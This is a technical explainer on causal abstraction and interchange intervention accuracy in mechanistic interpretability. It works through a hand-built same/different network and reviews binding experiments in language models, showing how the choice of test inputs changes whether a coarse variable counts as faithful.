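# How the choice of test inputs decides whether a coarse variable counts as a faithful description of a neural network

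## What does it mean for a coarse variable to describe a network faithfully?

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds them up, and passes the result on. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every weight and intermediate number, but a person can't tell from a list of millions of multiplications what the network computes on the way to its answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain this computation, ideally as a short algorithm a human can follow.

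Many short algorithms give the same answers as a given network, but most of them compute those answers differently. Causal abstraction is a theory of when an algorithm correctly describes the network's internal computation. Researchers test this by overwriting part of the network's internal state mid-run, making the corresponding change in the algorithm, and checking whether the two still give the same answer. They repeat this over many inputs and report how often the two agree, which depends on the inputs they chose.

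### A network and a simpler model of the same task

The network and the algorithm are both causal models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with its possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that determines the variable's value from the values of other variables. Intervening on a variable means replacing its mechanism with a chosen fixed value and letting everything downstream follow as usual. In a neural network, the units are the variables and the weighted sums are the mechanisms.

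Their running example comes from psychology. A subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether both pairs stand in the same relation. If both pairs match, or both mismatch, the answer is yes; if one matches and the other does not, it is no. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, while pigeons and various other species have not shown that they can. The obvious method is to check the first pair, check the second pair, and compare the two verdicts. As a causal model it has four inputs A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1, and three further variables:

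- B₁ is 1 if A₁ = A₂ (first pair same) and 0 otherwise.
- B₂ is 1 if A₃ = A₄ (second pair same) and 0 otherwise.
- C is 1 if B₁ = B₂ (same relation) and 0 otherwise.

This high-level model is supposed to describe a network with thirteen units: four inputs x₁ to x₄, two layers of four hidden units each (h₁ to h₄, then k₁ to k₄), and one output y. ReLU(n), a standard function in neural networks, is the larger of n and 0. The coefficients below are the network's weights.

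h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

k₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), k₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂), k₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂), k₄ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄)

y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄)

An output of 0 means "same relation" and anything above 0 means "different relation". The arithmetic is easier to follow after one simplification. At most one of h₁ and h₂ can be above zero, so their sum is just the gap between the first two inputs, |x₁ − x₂|. Call that gap p, and call the gap in the second pair q. Then k₁ + k₂ is |p − q|, k₃ is p, k₄ is q, and the whole network reduces to

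y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q)).

The minus signs in front of 0.99 need checking, because the paper gives the last column of weights as 1, 1, 0.99, 0.99. With 0/1 inputs there are only four cases to try:

| First pair | Second pair | Correct answer | y with −0.99 | y with +0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | same relation | 0 | 0 |
| different | same | different relation | 0.01 | 1.99 |
| same | different | different relation | 0.01 | 1.99 |
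| different | different | same relation | 0 | 1.98 |

With plus signs the network gets the bottom row wrong. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) build a larger version of this network and write out the function it computes. Both terms in that function have a minus sign, so −0.99 is the right reading. The weight can't be exactly −1, because one matching and one mismatched pair would then give 1 − 1 = 0, and the network would answer "same relation" to everything. With −0.99 the sum is 0.01, and only this 0.01 distinguishes the two answers.

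### Lining up the two models

To say that the high-level model describes the network, we need an alignment between them. An alignment assigns each high-level variable a group of network units and a rule that translates the states of those units into values of the variable. Here the inputs match one to one, and C corresponds to y, with C equal to 1 when y is 0 or less. B₁ ("first pair same or different") corresponds to h₁ and h₂, and is 1 when they are equal. B₂ corresponds to h₃ and h₄ in the same way. The high-level model leaves out the four k units.

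On 0/1 inputs, the pair (h₁, h₂) can take three states: (0, 0) when x₁ and x₂ match, (1, 0) when only x₁ is 1, and (0, 1) when only x₂ is 1. B₁ has only two values. It is a coarse variable because it has the value "different" for both (1, 0) and (0, 1), and so doesn't record which of the two inputs was 1.

People want coarse variables because the full low-level description of a network, though accurate, doesn't help them understand the principles behind its behaviour. The right level of coarseness depends on proportionality, the requirement that a description of a cause have neither too much nor too little detail for its effect. In the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example, a bird that pecks at anything red pecks at a crimson target because the target is red. Saying that it pecks because the target is crimson wrongly suggests that it would have ignored a scarlet one.

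### One swap, step by step

Both models give the right answer on all sixteen 0/1 inputs, but this doesn't establish the alignment, because a lookup table would give the right answers too. An interchange intervention, or swap, tests B₁ by replacing part of the internal state in a run on one input (the base) with the same part from a run on another input (the source).

Suppose the base is (0, 0, 1, 0), where only the first pair matches, and the source is (1, 0, 1, 1), where only the second pair matches. Both models output "different relation" for each input.

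In the high-level model, the swap sets B₁ to its source value, 0, while B₂ keeps its base value, also 0. The two are now equal, so C becomes 1 and the predicted answer flips to "same relation".

In the network, the swap changes (h₁, h₂) from its base value, (0, 0), to its source value, (1, 0). The other two hidden units keep their base values, (1, 0). k₁ and k₂ are then both ReLU(1 − 1) = 0, while k₃ and k₄ are both 1. The output is ReLU(0 + 0 − 0.99 − 0.99) = ReLU(−1.98) = 0, which means "same relation", as predicted.

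Neither run gives this answer by itself, which is why the swap is informative. Had the intervention simply carried the source's answer over into the base run, the output would have stayed at "different relation". (With +0.99 in the last layer the output would have been 1.98, and the swap would have failed.)

One success is a piece of evidence. For the high-level model to be an exact abstraction of the network, the agreement has to hold for every intervention in a stated set. Geiger, Harding and Icard write the condition roughly as

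τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i)), for every intervention i in the set.

L is the low-level model (the network) and H the high-level one. The map τ translates a full state of L into a full state of H, and ω translates an intervention on L into an intervention on H. Intervening on the network, running it and translating the result with τ must give the same high-level state as translating the intervention with ω and then running the high-level model. When this holds, mathematicians say that the diagram of these maps commutes.

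On 0/1 inputs, we can check the condition for every swap of B₁, since 16 possible bases and 16 possible sources give 256 swaps. The k units receive h₁ and h₂ only through their sum, which on these inputs is 0 when the first pair matches and 1 when it does not. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1), which B₁ merges, therefore have identical effects on everything downstream, and each of the 256 swaps produces one of the four cases that the network gets right. On other inputs the sum can take other values, and B₁ can fail.

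The definition needs the phrase "in a stated set" because some interventions create states that no input can produce. Suppose someone overwrites h₁ and h₂ with 1 and 1, which is such a state. The two units are equal, so the alignment rule, applied literally, translates this state as "same". But their sum is 2, so if the second pair matches, the output is ReLU(2 − 1.98) = 0.02, which means "different relation", while the high-level model gives "same relation". The abstraction fails on an intervention that shouldn't count. The theory handles this by letting the translation rule be undefined for some states, and in *Causal Abstraction* the rules for intermediate variables cover only states that some input produces. Swaps stay within that limit because every replacement state comes from a real run, so the inputs decide which internal states the test can reach.

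### From all-or-nothing to a score

Exact abstraction either holds or it doesn't, and for a network trained on anything complicated it rarely does. Researchers therefore use a graded measure of fidelity, the degree to which the high-level model predicts the network under matched interventions. The usual one is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. For a base b and a source s, write net(b, s) for the network's answer after the swap, translated into high-level terms, and alg(b, s) for the high-level model's answer after the same swap. If there are n possible inputs, then

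IIA = (1/n²) × the number of pairs (b, s) for which net(b, s) = alg(b, s).

This is the one-variable case of the definition that Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give. When a swap changes k variables at once, each with its own source, the sum runs over all combinations of one base and k sources, and n² becomes nᵏ⁺¹. Every combination gets equal weight. *Causal Abstraction* has a more general definition, the expected share of agreements when a probability distribution P supplies the interventions:

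IIA under P = the probability that net(b, s) = alg(b, s) when (b, s) is drawn from P.

In the faulty network, the one with +0.99, a swap of B₁ goes wrong exactly when the source's first pair and the base's second pair both mismatch. This happens in 64 of the 256 swaps, so the network's uniform IIA is 75%. If P includes only bases whose second pair matches, the same network scores 100%. If P always uses the same input as base and source, the swap changes nothing, and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy on inputs and outputs. That last case is why an explainer from the Stanford AI Lab presents IIA as a stricter test than behavioural accuracy, since a network can answer every question correctly and still fail under swaps, but how much stricter it is depends on P.

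A hand-built network can reserve two units for "first pair same or different", but training by gradient descent tends to spread a piece of information over many units that also carry other information. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, is a method for finding variables stored this way. Their toy network computes "P and Q" correctly, but its two hidden units hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Suppose P is false and Q is true in the base, and both are true in the source. Swapping in the source's value of P should make the answer true. Swapping the first hidden unit gives an output of about −0.26, which still means false. Rotating the hidden state back by 20 degrees, swapping the first coordinate and rotating forward again gives about 0.08, which means true. In a real network nobody knows the rotation beforehand, so DAS learns it. The experimenter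 draws bases and sources, uses the high-level model to work out the answer each swap should produce, and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent until the network's answers after the swaps match as often as possible. The network's weights never change. Researchers still compare newer methods with DAS. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) proposes one and points out that DAS needs both an executable high-level model and a curated list of base–source pairs with known answers.

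Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried DAS on networks they had trained on the same/different task. In the first hidden layer of a network with 16 units per layer, it found an alignment for the pair of variables "first pair same" and "second pair same" with an IIA of 100%. A search over groups of whole units, with no rotation, reached at most 60%. They also tried a high-level model whose only intermediate variable is the identity of the first object. That model also solves the task perfectly, because it can do all the comparing in the last step, but its IIA stayed near 50%, about chance. So IIA can separate algorithms that no test of inputs and outputs could, which is the best reason to take it seriously. These figures are the best of three runs, and they come from the same swaps that DAS used to learn its rotation.

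The uniform average in the definition can be computed exactly when there are few inputs. The larger hand-built network in *Causal Abstraction* takes four objects, each one of three shapes, which gives 81 inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and 531,441 combinations of a base with two. A program can go through all of them. In the DAS experiment the objects are random vectors of real numbers, so no one can list every input. Geiger, Wu and colleagues instead sampled 640,000 examples for learning each rotation and 19,200 for testing it, and they balanced all their datasets between the two answers. Balancing was sensible because two vectors drawn independently at random would almost never match, so nearly every unbalanced example would consist of two mismatched pairs and have the answer "same relation". But it means that their sampling rule, not the uniform average, decided how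 often each kind of swap counted.

Later work mostly builds this practice into the definition. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, averages over pairs of a base and a source, which it calls the "counterfactual" input. In its example, the base is 17 + 25, the source is 30 + 47, and the variable is the carried 1. Only the base has a carry, so after the swap the high-level model gives 32 instead of 42, and the language model under test should also give 32. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report on a competition in locating such variables, uses the same kind of proportion and calls it "faithfulness". *PLOT* (2026) defines IIA as the fraction of *evaluated* pairs that agree, and warns that a high value supports the alignment on those pairs but does not by itself establish an exact abstraction. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) criticizes the average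 itself because it does not show where in the input space the failures lie. An IIA of 90% could mean that one swap in ten fails roughly at random, or that the variable always works on most kinds of input and fails on one.

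## How can the same variable score 100% on some inputs and fail on others?

To see where the failures lie, we can split the average into parts. For a base b and a source s, let agree(b, s) be 1 if the network and the high-level model give the same answer after the swap, and 0 if they don't. If the intervention distribution P produces this pair with probability P(b, s), then

IIA under P = the sum of P(b, s) × agree(b, s) over all pairs.

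This is the same quantity as before, written out for a finite number of pairs. Now sort the pairs into groups G₁, G₂ and so on, with every pair in exactly one group. The sum splits the same way:

IIA under P = P(G₁) × IIA(G₁) + P(G₂) × IIA(G₂) + …

The overall score (IIA) is the average of the scores on each group of input pairs, weighted by the probability that the test draws a pair from that group. Suppose a variable in a network that adds numbers scores 100% on short numbers and 40% on long ones. The same variable in the same network scores 97% on a test with 5% long numbers and 70% on a test with half of each.

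P affects the score through its support, meaning which pairs can occur, and through its weights, meaning how often each one occurs. The score reaches 100% only if agree(b, s) is 1 for every pair with a probability above zero, so exact abstraction depends only on the support. (If inputs are real numbers, 100% means that failures have probability zero, which is slightly weaker than there being none.) Exact abstraction still holds when pairs are removed from the support, but adding pairs can create a failure.

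A score below 100% depends on both the support and the weights. If the support contains at least one success and one failure, reweighting the same pairs can produce any score strictly between 0% and 100%.

### A network that is right on every input

The hand-built same/different network has a weakness that 0/1 inputs never expose. Its output is ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q)), where p and q are the gaps in the two pairs, and anything above 0 means "different relation". The output is above 0 when

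larger gap − smaller gap > 0.99 × (larger gap + smaller gap),

which simplifies to 0.01 × larger gap > 1.99 × smaller gap. So the network answers "different relation" exactly when one gap is more than 199 times the other. If one gap is zero and the other isn't, this is the correct answer. If neither is zero, both pairs mismatch and the correct answer is "same relation", which the network gives only as long as the gaps are within a factor of 199 of each other. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues write 1 − ε where this network has 0.99. The factor is then 2/ε − 1, so a smaller ε raises the limit but doesn't remove it.

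Suppose this network receives inputs on two scales. In a small-scale input, every object is 0 or 1. In a large-scale input, every object is 2 or 1002. The large scale starts at 2 so that the two sets share no inputs. There are 16 inputs of each kind. If all 32 are equally likely, the two objects in each pair differ half the time, by 1 in small-scale inputs and by 1000 in large-scale ones.

The network answers all 32 inputs correctly. When both pairs mismatch, their gaps are equal, so their difference and the output are both 0. When only one pair mismatches, the output is 0.01 at the small scale and 10 at the large one, both above 0.

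A swap of B₁ ("first pair same or different") copies h₁ and h₂, which carry the gap in the first pair. After the swap the network therefore compares the source's first gap with the base's second gap. There are four cases, each equally common:

| Source's first pair | Base's second pair | High-level model predicts | Network, same scale | Network, different scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | same relation | same relation | same relation |
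| different | same | different relation | different relation | different relation |
| same | different | different relation | different relation | different relation |
| different | different | same relation | same relation | different relation |

The variable fails in the bottom right cell. For example, with the base (0, 0, 1, 0) and the source (1002, 2, 2, 2), the swap sets B₁ to "different". B₂ is already "different", so the high-level model predicts "same relation". But the network now combines a gap of 1000 with a gap of 1, and its output is 999 − 0.99 × 1001 = 8.01, which means "different relation".

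Swaps within a scale always succeed, and swaps across scales fail a quarter of the time. If a share r of the pairs in a test is cross-scale, the weighted sum is

IIA = (1 − r) × 100% + r × 75% = 1 − r/4.

| Pairs in the test | r | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| only same-scale pairs | 0 | 100% |
| all 1,024 pairs, equally weighted | 1/2 | 87.5% |
| only cross-scale pairs | 1 | 75% |

The quarter in this formula comes from pairs of objects being "different" half the time. If they were "different" with probability d, cross-scale swaps would fail with probability d², and IIA would be 1 − r × d². With three equally likely shapes, d would be two thirds, and a cross-scale test would score about 56%. A test that used only the bottom row of the table would score 0% across scales and 100% within them. Half of the failing swaps are on inert pairs, where the high-level model predicts that the swap changes nothing,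 so predictions of "no change" can also fail.

In this network, h₁ and h₂ depend only on the first pair, and h₃ and h₄ only on the second. A swap therefore puts the hidden units in the state they would have for a spliced input, with its first pair from the source and its second pair from the base. If the source and base come from the same scale, the spliced input is one of the 16 inputs at that scale, all of which the network gets right, so these swaps never fail. A swap across scales tests the network on a combination like (1002, 2, 1, 0), which is not one of the 32 inputs. In a trained network, the parts of the hidden state rarely separate this cleanly, and a swap may produce a state that no spliced input would.

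Testing each kind of input separately would miss these failures. B₁ scores 100% on the small-scale inputs and 100% on the large-scale ones, and the failures occur only in pairs that mix the two. With k equally common kinds of input, only 1/k of all base–source pairs stay within one kind, so testing ten kinds separately leaves 90% of the pairs untested. Researchers have measured similar losses in language models, though nobody knows beforehand which kinds of input will matter there.

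### A finer variable that works on every pair

B₁ fails because it merges a gap of 1 with a gap of 1000, which the network treats differently when the second pair's gap is also nonzero. We can fix this by giving B₁ and B₂ three values each: "same", "different by 1" and "different by 1000". The high-level model then answers "same relation" when the two values are equal and "different relation" otherwise. The network agrees with this model on all nine combinations of values, so IIA is 100% for every r.

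When one pair has a gap of 1 and the other a gap of 1000, the new model predicts "different relation". This is the wrong answer to the task, since both pairs mismatch, but it correctly predicts what the network does. A high-level model is meant to describe the network, including its mistakes.

The finer variable is still coarse, because it doesn't record which of the two objects was larger. The network never uses that information. But the variable would have to change again if we added a third kind of input, with gaps of 30. The network outputs 0 for 30 against 1 (29 − 30.69 is negative) and for 30 against 1000 (970 − 1019.7 is negative), so it treats 30 as the same kind of difference as both, even though it treats 1 and 1000 as different kinds. This means "different by 30" can't be merged with "different by 1" or "different by 1000", and the final step can no longer just check whether the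 two values are equal. The high-level model would need a fourth value and a table of which values go together. To handle gaps of any size, the variable has to be the gap itself, and the final step has to check whether one gap is more than 199 times the other. That model is exact on every swap at every scale, but it's close to a restatement of the network.

A coarse variable can merge two internal states only if they have the same effect on the output in every situation the test can produce. Widening the support adds situations, so it can force us to split values but never lets us merge more of them.

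In trained networks too, a variable can score 100% even though the states it describes are more detailed. Geiger, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence entails another, using pairs of sentences that differed in a single word. With DAS they found an alignment with 100% IIA for a two-valued variable recording whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". But this representation could be decomposed into representations of the two words, so it was more like a record of both words than of the relation between them. (In the networks they trained on the same/different task, the "same" variables didn't decompose in this way.) The extra detail didn't lower the score on the swaps they tried, just as the size of the gap in the two-scale network doesn't lower the score until a swap crosses scales.

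### How far a score carries over to another distribution

If someone has measured IIA under one distribution and cares about another, two limits on the change follow directly from the definition.

One uses total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of pairs. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no pair in common. IIA is itself the probability of a set, namely the set of pairs on which the network and the high-level model agree. So

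|IIA under the new distribution − IIA under the old| ≤ total variation distance.

In the two-scale network, suppose the share of cross-scale pairs rises from 10% to 30%. The distance between the two distributions is 0.2, so the score can fall by at most 20 points. It falls by only 5, from 97.5% to 92.5%, because three quarters of the added cross-scale pairs are successes. If all of them were failures, the score would fall by the full 20 points.

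The other limit concerns failures alone. Suppose that no pair is more than w times as likely under the new distribution as under the old. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of the failing pairs. Each of those probabilities grows at most w-fold, so

failure rate under the new distribution ≤ w × failure rate under the old.

When the share of cross-scale pairs rises from 10% to 30%, the failure rate also triples, from 2.5% to 7.5%, which is exactly the most the limit allows.

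Which limit is more useful depends on how the test changes. Suppose a variable scores 99% on a broad test where all pairs are equally likely, and a narrower test draws uniformly from only a tenth of those pairs. Each remaining pair is then ten times as likely as before, so the failure rate is at most 10%. The total variation distance between the tests is 0.9, which by itself would allow a score as low as 9%. If the broad score had been 90%, though, the same tenfold increase could raise the failure rate from 10% to 100%. This is the basis for the complaint that a 90% average may hide one kind of input where the variable never works. A score of exactly 100% stays at 100% under any such narrowing, because none of the original pairs failed.

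Both limits run out at the edge of the old support. If a pair had probability zero before and can occur now, no finite w covers it. Total variation distance still gives a number, but only by treating every new pair as a possible failure. If a fraction u of the new pairs lies outside the old support, and w is the largest increase among the old pairs, then the most we can claim is

new failure rate ≤ w × old failure rate + u.

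If a variable scores 100% on same-scale pairs, it will fail on at most a share r of the pairs in a test where a share r are cross-scale. The actual failure rate is r/4 for the two-valued B₁ and zero for the three-valued one. Both variables score 100% on same-scale pairs, so testing more of those pairs can't distinguish them.

### Average case and worst case

Researchers who relax exact abstraction must choose a replacement for agreement on every intervention. One choice is an average, but *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) begins with the worst case.

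Approximate abstraction relies on a distance between states of the high-level model, which the researcher picks to suit the application. For each low-level intervention and each setting of the model's outside inputs, there are two ways to get a high-level state. One is to run the low-level model and translate the resulting state, and the other is to translate the intervention and inputs and then run the high-level model. Exact abstraction requires the two results to agree. The distance between the models is the largest gap between the results over all allowed interventions and inputs, under the matching of low-level inputs to high-level ones that makes this gap smallest. If this distance is at most α, the high-level model is an approximate abstraction with error α, and an α of zero means exact abstraction.

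*Causal Abstraction* gives a looser template that combines a measure of similarity between states, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that summarizes the similarities as one number. IIA is the case where similarity is 1 for matching outputs and 0 otherwise, and the statistic is the expected value. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues also give an example with numerical error. One model adds two whole numbers and keeps the last digit of the sum, while the other keeps the last digit of each number and adds those. The results differ by 10 if adding the last digits produces a carry and by 0 if it doesn't. Of the 100 pairs of digits, 45 produce a carry, so the average error is 4.5 and the worst-case error is 10. Both would be 0 if all the last digits were between 0 and 4, and 10 if they were all between 5 and 9.

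A worst-case measure, like exact abstraction, depends only on the support, the set of cases that can occur, so drawing the hard cases less often doesn't improve it. But it can't distinguish one failure in a million from failure everywhere. In the two-scale network, if any two different states are a distance of 1 apart, the worst-case error is 0 without cross-scale pairs and 1 if even one allowed swap fails.

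Beckers and colleagues argue that the worst case is not always the right thing to measure, because the point of an abstraction is often to leave out rare boundary cases. The ideal gas law, for example, covers only gases in equilibrium. They also give the example of setting a room to 70°F. Superheating a corner and freezing the rest could produce that average temperature, but people who turn up the heating don't intend this, and if we know that the heater has a fan, a roughly even temperature is far more likely. They therefore define an intervention distribution, which gives the probability of each low-level way of carrying out a given high-level intervention. Their measure averages over these ways and over the inputs, and takes the worst case only over the high-level interventions.

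How much the choice matters shows up in the two-scale network. Let 10% of the inputs be large-scale, and draw bases and sources independently. The cross-scale share r is then 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. Counting only swaps of the two-valued B₁, and matching the inputs of the two models one to one, the measures give:

| What the measure does | Error |
|---|---|
| average over bases, replacement states and values of B₁ (IIA) | 4.5% |
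| average over bases and replacement states, worst value of B₁ | 9% |
| average over bases, worst replacement state | 45% |
| worst case over everything | 100% |

The 9% is twice the 4.5% because setting B₁ to "same" never fails, and IIA includes those swaps in its average. The 45% comes from the replacement state with a gap of 1000, which fails whenever the base is small-scale (90% of the time) and the base's second pair mismatches (half the time). Beckers and colleagues define the three measures below the first row. All four rows use the same network, variable and inputs.

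Someone could argue that a good description may ignore a gap of 1000 next to a gap of 1, because no input in the data contains that combination. I think this is a fair defence of B₁ as a summary of how the network behaves on those 32 inputs, but not of the claim that the network passes on only whether the first pair matched, because the size of the gap reaches the last layer and can change the answer. Beckers and colleagues require the intervention distribution to give a probability above zero to every allowed low-level way of carrying out the high-level intervention, so odd cases can be rare but not missing. Excluding a case altogether means removing it from the set of allowed interventions, which is a stated part of the model. With IIA, a sampling rule can exclude a case without anyone having decided to.

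### Only states that real inputs produce

An average and a worst case are both taken over a set of interventions, so a researcher has to decide which replacement states to include. The strictest choice allows the units to be set to any numbers. Under that choice, no two-valued variable describes the same/different network, whatever rule translates units into values. The network matches a first-pair gap of 30 with second-pair gaps of both 1 and 1000, so the second-pair gaps of 1 and 1000 would need the same value. It also matches a first-pair gap of 1 with a second-pair gap of 1, so it would have to match that first-pair gap with a second-pair gap of 1000 too, but it doesn't.

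Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, use the term "interchange abstraction" for the weaker condition that swaps test. It requires the two models to agree only when the replacement states come from runs on actual inputs. The restriction is practical because researchers often can't check arbitrary states but can check those that the network produces. Lorenz and Tull show that interchange abstraction is the same as constructive abstraction, their term for the strict condition, restricted to such states.

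Geiger, Harding and Icard also use the term "constructive abstraction", but for the version whose translation rules may be undefined for some states. This version is closer to Lorenz and Tull's interchange abstraction than you might expect from the shared name.

The phrase "states that real inputs produce" applies to each part of the network separately. In the failing cross-scale swap, some large-scale input produces the state (1000, 0) of h₁ and h₂, and some small-scale input produces the state (1, 0) of h₃ and h₄, but none of the 32 inputs produces both. The swap still counts under the definition, because each high-level variable can take its state from a different input and the definition requires agreement for all such combinations.

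The two-valued model is an interchange abstraction of the network on the 16 small-scale inputs and the 16 large-scale inputs separately, but not on all 32 together. Swapping B₁ and B₂ at once, each from its own source, gives 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 combinations of a base and two sources. The swap fails in the 4,096 combinations where the sources come from different scales and both copied pairs mismatch.

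## Which variables found in language models hold on narrow inputs and fail on broader ones?

We could predict which swaps would fail in the two-scale network because we had chosen its weights and inputs ourselves. Gradient descent sets a language model's weights, so researchers learn where a variable fails only by testing it on more kinds of input. For example, a variable that records where in a list a fact appears worked on lists of two or three facts but often failed in the middle of longer ones.

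The lists look like "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", followed by a question such as "Who loves pie?". To answer, a model has to keep track of which name goes with which food. Researchers call this binding. Each name and its food form a group.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Each token has a list of numbers, called the residual stream, that a stack of layers updates in turn. Layers do this partly through attention, which copies information from earlier tokens but never from later ones. The model's answer comes from the residual stream of the last token, so researchers often swap the state there.

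### Evidence from two groups

According to the positional account, the model works out the number of the group the question is about, then fetches the answer from the group with that number. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) found strong evidence for this in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, using short stories where two characters each fill a container with a drink. In one experiment, the correct answer for the base story is "coffee", the second drink mentioned. The source story reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks. Its answer is "tea", the first drink mentioned.

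Copying the last token's residual stream from the source run into the base run of Llama-3-70B at any layer from 34 to 52 changed the answer to "beer", the first drink in the base story. Beer is not the right answer to either story, so the copied state must have carried something like "first" rather than a particular drink. After layer 56, the same swap gave "tea", because the model had retrieved the word by then.

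The swap is well designed, but Prakash and colleagues tested it on a narrow set of inputs. They used 80 samples, all of which the model answered correctly. Each story has only two groups, one first and one last, so the test includes no middle positions. An earlier study, *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), also tested the role of position on two pairs.

### Swaps that separate three accounts

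Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, compared the positional account with two others. Each is a high-level model with one intermediate variable:

- In the positional account, the variable is the number of the group in question, and the model outputs the food from that group.
- In the lexical account, the variable is the word in the question, such as "Ann", and the model outputs the food from Ann's group.
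- In the reflexive account, the variable is a pointer to the answer word itself, and the model outputs that word if it occurs in the text.

The reflexive account uses a pointer because information can't flow back from later tokens to earlier ones. In "Tim loves tea", the token "Tim" can't receive information about "tea", so it has no label that would match "tea" in the question "Who loves tea?" Instead, the token "tea" can pick up a pointer to "Tim" when the model reads it, and the question can retrieve that pointer later.

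All three accounts give the right answer to every question, so only swaps can tell them apart, and many swaps can't. Suppose the base and source contain the same list, the base asks about Tim and the source asks about Ann. Ann's group number, her name and her food all lead to the same word, so the three accounts make the same prediction. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore rearranged the source list:

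- Base: "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"
- Source: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

| Account | What the swap brings from the source | Predicted answer in the base |
|---|---|---|
| positional | group 2 | jam |
| lexical | Ann | ale |
| reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie |
| swap has no effect | nothing | tea |

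Four different predictions need at least four groups, so no test on two groups could have made this comparison.

The reflexive prediction can't distinguish a copied pointer from a copied answer, because "pie" is also the source's own answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated the two with a source whose answer, "cod", doesn't occur in the base list. A copied answer would still produce "cod", while a copied pointer would have nothing to point to. At the layer they used for their main swaps, the model didn't output "cod", but one layer later it did. So the earlier state holds a pointer, which the model turns into a word at the next layer.

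They also found that when the base list lacks the word that the lexical or reflexive variable points to, the model uses position alone. In the story experiment, the source's drinks were new, so a pointer to "tea" had no match in the base story. Prakash and colleagues' choice of source stories, as well as the short lists, may therefore have favoured the positional account.

### Twenty groups

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They wrote ten binding tasks, with sentences about topics such as boxes, music festivals and chemistry experiments. They ran all nine models on two of the tasks, but only two of the smaller models on all ten. In each case they swapped the last token's whole residual stream at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer.

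With 20 groups, the positional account works best at the ends of the list and worst in the middle. If the swap brings in the number of the first or last group, the model nearly always answers from that group. In the middle of the list, the account explains only about 20% of the small Gemma model's behaviour. All nine models showed this general pattern, though within the Qwen family the positional variable worked better in larger models.

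Many of the remaining answers match none of the three accounts. They come mostly from groups near the position that the swap brought in, and become rarer with distance, so the network does represent position, but imprecisely. The other two variables compensate for this imprecision. The reflexive variable matters more when the answer is the first word of its group, the lexical variable matters more when it is the last, and both contribute when it is in between.

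Longer lists also make longer texts, so text length could have caused the failures. To check this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded shorter lists with sentences that contain nothing to bind, until every text was as long as one with 20 groups. The results barely changed, so the number of groups matters, not the length of the text. As lists grew from 3 to 20 groups, the positional account got steadily worse in the middle. The middle, meaning every group except the first and last, also grew from one group to 18. A longer list therefore lowers an average over all positions both by adding failures in the middle and by giving the middle more weight.

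The choice of base and source inputs could hide this failure. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional variable point to the same group as the lexical or reflexive one, the model consistently answered from that group. A test that used only such pairs would give the positional account a high score, even for groups in the middle of a list of 20. The simplest way to make a source, which is to repeat the base list and change only the question, produces a pair of this kind.

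The pattern held across twelve phrasings for each group, and when filler sentences between the groups made the input roughly ten times longer in tokens. But with 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal had almost vanished from the first half of the list, except for the first group, and the lexical variable had weakened too. Results for a compact list of 20 facts therefore can't be assumed to hold when the same facts are spread over a long document.

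### Mixing the three variables

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then built a high-level model with all three variables. Let i_P, i_L and i_R be the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive variables point to. The combined model gives group i a score:

score of group i = w_pos × bell(i, centred on i_P) + w_lex[i_L] if i = i_L + w_ref[i_R] if i = i_R.

The bell curve represents the blurred position. Its width is a quadratic function of i_P, so it can be narrow at the ends of the list and wide in the middle. The lexical and reflexive terms each add weight to a single group, in an amount that depends on the group's place in the list.

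They fitted the weights to the small Gemma model's behaviour under swaps. For each of the 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 combinations of the three positions, they averaged the model's answer probabilities over 150 swaps. They used 70% of these averages for fitting and split the rest between validation and testing. The table gives the similarity between predicted and actual probabilities on the music task, from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical.

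| High-level model | Answer is first in its group | Answer is second | Answer is third |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| blurred position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| all three variables | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The paper's "95% agreement" refers to the third row. It compares average probabilities rather than counting the swaps that gave the predicted word, so it is not an IIA of 95%. On this scale, a model that spreads its guess evenly over all 20 groups scores about 0.5, more than the exact-position model. The exact-position model scores so low partly because it gives zero probability to neighbouring groups. Blurring the position, without adding a new variable, recovers much of the loss.

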